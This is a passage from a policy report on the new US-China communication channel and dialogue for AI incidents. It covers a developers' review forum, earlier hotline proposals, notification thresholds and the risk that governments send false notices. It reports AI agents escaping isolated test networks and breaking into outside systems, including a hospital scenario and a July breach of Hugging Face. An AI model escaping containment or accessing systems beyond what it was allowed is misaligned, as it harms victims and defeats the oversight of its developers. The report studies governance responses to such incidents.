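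It is harder to agree on whether A should have restarted the test on Thursday, after the contractor had corrected the setting. B's engineer thinks this broke the rule on confirming containment, because nobody had looked for other routes. A answers that the practices do not require such a search. The forum has no power to rule on this, but all three developers expect to face the same question someday. They draft an understanding that someone outside the testing team must try to escape from a network before agents return to it. A adopts it for future tests without admitting that it did anything wrong in the last one.

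Thirty days after the alert, the forum publishes a short account of the faulty setting. The developers have chosen not to be named, and the shipping company has also asked not to be. At ninety days, A and B report that they now check outgoing traffic continuously. C has not finished, and the staff put its delay on the agenda for the next meeting. If the shipping company sues A, its lawyers can demand the logs but not the notes of the discussion.

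The engineer who received A's alert could easily have seen two failed passwords, decided that no harm had been done and closed the alert. The forum's staff would then have had only B's report of some unexplained traffic, and no reason to warn C, whose agents were already getting out.

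## What have states agreed or proposed for AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents such as an American company's AI agent breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers. A review forum made up only of American companies could not explain such an incident to Beijing. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks, which could one day examine incidents afterwards. By late November, neither government appeared to have said which office would answer messages or how serious an incident had to be before one of them sent a message.

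### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, much like its earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised discussion of security risks.

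When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to resume talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

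Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its summary on the 25th, and the Chinese government followed with its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The summaries match closely, and both announce a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government "in November".

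The two governments also used different names for the technology. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, and said the leaders had agreed on the name. The Chinese text kept "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. The difference could matter if the two sides do not mean the same thing. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the system involved was not capable enough to count. One sentence in an implementing understanding could settle which systems are covered.

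On 28 September China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue as part of their existing trade consultations and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits this account better than that of Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, which describes the November talks as the first.

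In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Each country would also be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

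The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. No written statement released after the talks included the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

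| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** | Announced in writing | Announced in writing |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed in writing to set it up | Agreed in writing to set it up |
| **First session in September** | The phrase "next exchange" suggests it | The commerce ministry confirmed it |
| **Comparing ways to test models** | Bessent expects this | Absent from the public summary |
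| **"Joint guardrails"** | Trump announced them | General promise of more cooperation on AI |
| **Humans in major military decisions** | Bessent reported a pledge | Xi spoke of human control over AI in general |

The military pledge would go further than the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. But without a common text, the United States would find it hard to hold China to it. American delegates had the same difficulty in 1975 when they complained about the Soviet SS-19 missile. Bessent's version also leaves unclear what makes an operation "major" and whether approving a computer's recommendation counts as being involved.

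### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and he sat beside Trump there, so officials may have counted the summit as the promised exchange. They may also have met privately. The Chinese authorities publicised two military meetings that month: the maritime talks in Shanghai and a working group on crisis communication that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, Global Times reported.

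No rules for the channel seem to have appeared either. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert. That is not yet a bad sign. The Standing Consultative Commission formally came into existence seven months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, and its delegates took another five months to approve their regulations. The American risk reduction centre opened more than six months after the agreement that created it.

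Putting the dialogue under the trade talks is more worrying. It has some advantages, since Bessent and He already meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But neither runs the agencies that investigate computer intrusions, and both handle some of the most bitter disputes between the two countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The summit went ahead three days later, so the arrangement survived this first test. A worse quarrel over chips could still lead either side to cancel an AI session, as China cancelled maritime talks because of Taiwan.

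Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries start with a short list of technical risks and discuss export controls separately. Limits on which models companies may release would come later, if at all, once the two countries had built some trust.

### A government can warn only of what it knows

Private companies build and test most advanced models, so a government will often depend on a company to tell it about an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. He also expected the channel to need its own technical staff.

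Neither country has rules designed for this purpose. The American reporting laws described earlier are state laws, and the offices that receive the reports have no announced role in the channel. China's 2023 rule on generative AI was not written for cases such as an agent escaping from a test.

The breach of Hugging Face shows how a government could mislead a rival without lying. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company and everything else had happened on the same dates. OpenAI's agents break in between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July the victim announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it, and China asks the United States whether an American system was responsible. US officials call OpenAI, whose staff do not yet know that their agents did it, so the United States replies that it knows of no American involvement. On 20 July OpenAI matches its records with the victim's, and the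 United States has to change its answer. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that the first answer was a lie.

The agreement should therefore let a government reply that it does not know yet and has asked its companies. Each government would also need a way to make companies search their records by a deadline when a question arrives. In the July example, such a search might have found the answer sooner.

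### Earlier proposals

Researchers had been proposing agreements on AI incidents for several years. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested one between armed forces, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, to cover incidents involving autonomous military systems such as uncrewed ships and aircraft. In 2023 Sarah Shoker and her co-authors wrote about confidence-building measures for AI, steps that help rivals understand and predict each other's conduct. The measures included crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports, and involved companies as well as governments.

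Christian Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, described two emergencies in which leaders might need to talk immediately. In one, an American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China's military that the system's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian AI from a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to access systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing may then have only minutes to work together. The channel Bessent has described might not cover this second case, because he speaks of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models.

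A short undated paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes the most specific rules. Governments would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses of more than $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and a joint working group of developers from both countries would review them.

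The 48-hour deadline is less practical than it looks because it runs from the incident, not from its discovery. For the July breach, it would have expired on 15 July, five days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI also took about two months to discover its agent's intrusion into the Australian health-statistics site. Starting the clock at discovery would be fairer, but it would reward companies that made little effort to detect incidents.

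Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, come closest to proposing a standing review forum. They borrow from the US–China maritime talks, which they think show that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The subgroups would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write procedures for notices and consult after incidents. Military AI accidents in the physical world would go to existing defence channels. That seems right for Ruhl's drone swarm, which a Treasury secretary would have no power to recall.

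| | Trigger | Participants | Content of a notice | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruhl** | AI behaviour that could cause a crisis | Leaders and armed forces | For example, that the behaviour is unintended | Joint efforts to contain the incident |
| **48-hour scheme** | Fixed levels of harm, loss or disruption | National contact points and developers | The failure, its impact, containment, next steps and a description of the model | Review by developers from both countries |
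| **Godek and Elmgren** | For the dialogue to define | Officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists | For the dialogue to define | Consultation and review |
| **US–China incident channel** | A "serious" incident, undefined | Bessent and He lead the dialogue; no office named for alerts | Not announced | Not announced |

The joint working group in the 48-hour scheme would bring together the people best able to understand a failure. But American and Chinese engineers would be examining their competitors' mistakes, and their governments would probably restrict what they could say. Godek and Elmgren's plan puts officials and company engineers in the same subgroups, which would slow the discussion but let someone with authority decide immediately what to disclose.

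### Which incidents should count?

Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. These two notification thresholds and that of the 48-hour scheme would give different results in quite ordinary cases:

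| | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | 48-hour scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An agent enters a foreign government's website but does no damage** | Report | No report | No report |
| **An accidental attack closes a foreign hospital for a day** | Report | Report | Report |
| **A self-driving car seriously injures two people in its own country** | No report | Unclear | Report |

The 48-hour scheme covers incidents whether or not they crossed a border, so it would fill the channel with reports of car crashes that don't concern the other government. A threshold based on harm would cover too few incidents. It would have excluded OpenAI's agent on the Australian site, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records about individual patients. Australian officials could not have known that when they first saw the intrusion, and the dangerous period is the first few days.

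Two levels of notification would probably work better than one. Governments could send an urgent alert when an agent reached critical infrastructure or caused serious harm in the other country, and list lesser intrusions in a monthly message, which would also give officers regular practice. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The rules could name such systems in advance, so that a duty officer would not have to decide whether to alert the leaders.

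Sisson also distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have more reason to report accidents, since few would announce their own attacks. A message accusing the other side of an attack would probably get a noncommittal answer, like the one Moscow gave Washington about election interference in 2016.

### Accident or excuse?

Investigators may be able to tell which model carried out an intrusion, or which company's servers it came from, without knowing who gave the order. A criminal can rent access to a model, and anyone can run one that its developer has published. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese model to build a worm like the Toronto researchers' worm, the Chinese government might know less about the attack than the victim did, but it could still have to explain the attack through the channel because the model was Chinese.

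A warning is also easy to fake. A government caught using AI to spy could claim that an agent had escaped from a test, and the recipient would have to judge how likely the claim was to be true.

Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a port's computer system and think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is there by accident. Suppose the United States always sends a notice after an accident, and also sends a false one after a fraction f of deliberate intrusions. Once a notice arrives, the chance of an accident is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4f). If the United States would lie about nine in ten deliberate intrusions, the chance is about 63 per cent, barely higher than before the notice. It rises to about 94 per cent if the United States would lie about only one in ten. These numbers are invented, but in general a notice is useful only if lying is difficult or would harm the sender.

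The channel could discourage lying by requiring a sender to stop the agent at once, help the victim remove it, and let technical staff see some of the logs within a few days. A spy agency would dislike all three requirements, but none would prove that the sender was telling the truth, because governments and agents can both falsify logs.

Silence is harder to interpret. In the example so far, the United States reports every accident, so if no notice comes, Chinese officials should conclude that the intrusion was deliberate. If American companies told their government about only half of their accidents, and Washington still lied about one deliberate intrusion in ten, the chance that an unreported intrusion was an accident would be 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.36), or about 45 per cent. Officials in Beijing who believed that American reporting was complete would treat all of the unreported accidents as attacks.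 Without good company reporting, a channel could therefore make an accident more dangerous than it would be with no channel.

A government could abuse the channel in milder ways. It could hide one serious report among many trivial ones, or ask a question mainly to find out what the other side had detected. It could also announce that it had sent a warning about a rival's model, to scare away the rival's customers. Keeping individual notices private would discourage such announcements.

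### Secrets, rivalry and the habit of talking

The sceptics' most practical objection is that an honest notice reveals secrets. If Washington had sent China a full account of OpenAI's July tests, Beijing would have learned what an American company's models could do and how they had broken out of an isolated network. The 48-hour scheme would include a model card, a document describing a model and its abilities. Neither government seems likely to send one for an unreleased model. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

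The first notice could leave most of this out and give the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, whether the agent was still running and how the victim could recognise it. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could obstruct even that.

Rivalry also limits cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump spoke of joint safeguards and also said "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. If both leaders believe that, neither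 will accept a procedure that might slow his own country's companies.

McGuire's argument is stronger against shared limits on AI development than against an alert system, because telling China that an agent has escaped does not require an American company to delay its next model. McGuire himself thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

Supporters mostly cite the danger of misunderstanding. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that either side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The Hugging Face breach in July showed that AI agents can attack an outside organisation without anyone ordering it, so such a misunderstanding between governments is at least plausible. It did not happen in that case, where the attacker and victim were both companies and soon talked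 to each other.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, propose that the US and Chinese governments establish routine contact before they need it. The American message to Moscow on 11 September 2001 is good evidence for this, but China's refusal to take the Pentagon's call in 2023 is evidence against relying too much on such contact.

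Both cases support the modest claim that practice helps when both sides want to reassure each other, but it cannot make them want to. An AI accident is a fairly promising case because the government whose company caused it will usually want to show that it did not intend harm. It is doubtful, though, whether the other government will answer the call and listen.

### Is it a hotline or a review forum?

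The incident channel is not yet a hotline as this report uses the term, which requires a permanent line between named offices. The two governments may have chosen the offices without announcing them, and they could reasonably keep telephone numbers and equipment secret. But companies need to know which part of their own government to alert, so that cannot be kept secret from them.

The dialogue is also not a standing review forum. It has leaders and has apparently met once, but Bessent and He have not announced a regular schedule or said whether either side may raise an incident that the other would rather not discuss. If both sides had to approve the agenda, as in the maritime talks, a government could keep its own failures off it. The Standing Consultative Commission's more open rule would suit the AI dialogue better.

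The dialogue could grow into a forum fairly easily. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The two sides could begin with public incidents, such as the July breach, because neither would have to reveal much. Each could describe what it would have told the other, and when. They would quickly learn whether they meant the same thing by a serious incident, and where their companies' reports would not have arrived.

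Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By then their officials could designate two offices, exchange a test message and set a date for the next session, without first settling disagreements over chips or what to call the technology.
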